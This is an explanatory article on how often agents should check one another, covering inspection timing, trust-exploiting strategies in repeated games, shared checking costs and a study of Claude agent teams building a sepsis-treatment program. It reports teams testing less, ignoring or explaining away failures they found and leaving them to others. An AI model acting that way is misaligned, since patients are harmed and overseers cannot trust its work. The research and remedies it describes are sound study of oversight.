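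The best timing also depends on what the buyer wants from a check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality changes over time. Fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little, while random dates are best when it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard. If both matter, the regulator should wait a fixed period after each inspection and then inspect at random times.

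Quality persists in this model, so a firm that slacks during the quiet period may still have poor quality when inspections resume. A seller that can switch between careful and careless work from one file to the next would use the quiet period to cheat. The mixed schedule therefore suits a buyer worried that the seller will drift or switch to a cheaper model, but not one worried about careless work on selected days.

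### Strategies that stop checking

Agents that check less can lose to agents that exploit them, so trust might not survive in a competitive market. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had people using intelligent machines in mind, but the players are abstract and could equally be two programs. The game uses the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's model, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and cheating a cooperator earns 2. A player loses 0.25 in each round that it checks what its partner did.

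Five strategies compete in a population of 100. One always cooperates and another always defects, so neither checks its partner's moves. Tit-for-tat checks every round and copies the partner's last move. The *truster* begins as tit-for-tat, but once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The *trust exploiter* cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects. Players tend to copy others that earn more, and occasionally try a new strategy.

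Trusters do well because they check less, and each check reduces their payoff. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each lose 12.5 to checks, while two trusters each lose about 3.7. The truster was the most common strategy when a check reduced payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, the population mostly defected, but it still cooperated more than a population without trust-based strategies.

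How easily an exploiter can profit depends on how often the truster keeps checking. The table is calculated from the payoffs above for a game of 50 rounds.

| Chance of a check each round | Rounds of undetected cheating | Exploiter earns from a truster | Two trusters each earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 4% | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| 1% | 38 | 78 | 49 |

An agent gains more by exploiting a truster than by being one only if the truster checks less than about once in 29 rounds. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of checking worked best. When trusters checked very rarely, exploiters took over if each check took a moderate amount off the truster's payoff. If each check took off only a little, checking so rarely even led to less cooperation than there would have been without trust-based strategies.

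Longer relationships favoured trust because an exploiter gains only until a check exposes it, while honest partners gain in every round. In games of about 20 rounds with stakes 1,000 times higher, exploiters were by far the most common, and trusters almost disappeared. In longer games, trusters could remain the most common strategy even at high stakes. Longer relationships therefore make it safer to check less often, but not to stop checking.

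Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) later added accidental errors in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. A single error can trap two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation, whereas a truster misses most errors because it doesn't check most rounds. For example, a partner that makes an error in 2% of rounds has a 61% chance of making at least one in 47 rounds, but a truster that checks a quarter of those rounds has only a 21% chance of catching one. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when the error rate was about 2–3%. Checking 4% of rounds instead of 25% helped in two games with a weaker temptation to defect, but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

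Their truster still never forgives a slip that it catches, which is a serious flaw in a long-lived system. Over 1,000 rounds, it would have more than a 99% chance of catching at least one accidental slip, and it would then check every round. A buyer would do better to check the next few files and restore its trust if they are good. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that exploiters might abuse such forgiveness, but point out that the exploiters would first have to cooperate for a long time.

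### What it costs to check everyone

So far, one buyer has been checking one seller. If every agent checks every other, *n* agents make *n*(*n* − 1) checks a round, which is 380 for 20 agents and 39,800 for 200. At $10 a check, each agent's bill rises from $190 to $1,990 a round.

Each agent's total cost rises more slowly with the number of partners if the agent divides a fixed amount of work among them. Each partner can then do less damage, so the best interval between checks gets longer. Under the interval formula, the total cost grows with the square root of the number of partners, so going from 19 partners to 199 roughly triples it instead of multiplying it by ten.

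Sharing the checks saves much more. Suppose one checker tests a seller on behalf of 199 buyers, each of which would lose $40 a day after a bad change. Because the group would lose 199 times as much as a single buyer, it is worth testing the seller about every 17 hours instead of every 10 days. Checks and damage together cost the group about $28 a day, compared with $398 if every buyer checked separately.

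However, all 199 buyers now depend on one checker. If it misses a bad change, all of them will be misled and nobody will know. If each buyer had a separate checker that independently missed a bad change 2% of the time, about four buyers would be misled and the other 195 could warn them. To reduce the risk of relying on one checker, each buyer can repeat the shared check a random 1% of the time. This adds only about two checks a round for each seller and gives an 86% chance that at least one buyer checks the seller itself.

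But each buyer saves money by leaving these extra checks to the others. Suppose an undetected change would cost each buyer ten times as much as a check. A lone buyer would always check. With two or more, a buyer is indifferent between checking and not checking when there is a 10% chance that nobody else checks. If all of them behave alike, adding buyers raises the chance that nobody checks, from 1% with two buyers to 7.5% with nine and almost 10% with 200.

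### Why AI agents check less in teams

AI agents can neglect checks even when they share a goal and have nothing to gain by leaving the work to others. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause.

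In their main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Agents had to choose between safety and cost, because catching enough cases required treating 27 of the 100 test patients, which would already bring the average to about $1,445.

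Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmer agents that could not message one another. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers compared five models, with about 30 runs of each design per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

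The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than single agents did, and so found fewer of its failures. They also more often ignored the failures they did find, explained them away or left them to somebody else. This is *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Each programmer kept to its own part, which is sensible when following instructions but leaves nobody responsible for the whole program.

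Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. In the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers did not control these behaviours, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points averaged over the five models.

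| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The safety lead held that responsibility alone and could change any file. Having a safety lead closed the gap in the sepsis task on average, though it had no effect with Opus 4.1. It did little for the recommender unless the manager also wrote a safety specification. Using the lead and the specification together was the most reliable remedy across both tasks.

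### Would the problem grow over months?

Each run in this study ended when the team finished its program, so the results don't show whether teams become more or less careful with time. A team that keeps running may do better because it gets more chances to notice a fault. At least one agent discovered harm in about 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task. If a permanent team had the same independent chance each month, it would have a 98% chance of discovering the harm within a year. At the recommender's rate of 7%, the chance would be 58%.

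The months are unlikely to be independent, however. If nobody tests the whole program in January because it is nobody's job, probably nobody will test it in February either. After a year without reported faults, the agents may also decide that testing is unnecessary, even though there may be no reports only because nobody looked. And if the safety lead leaves and its replacement inherits its files but not its duty, the nine agents will again each look after only their own part.

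The problem therefore seems more likely to grow where faults stay hidden, and to shrink where their consequences reach a particular agent. If a hospital told the safety lead about every missed sepsis case, the lead would find it hard to keep neglecting the tests, but invented postcodes could go unnoticed for years. Researchers could test this by running the same teams for several months, introducing a fault at a random time and replacing the safety lead halfway through. Until they do, an operator should write the lead's duty into the role, so a successor inherits it, and have someone outside the team check at random that the lead is still testing the whole system.
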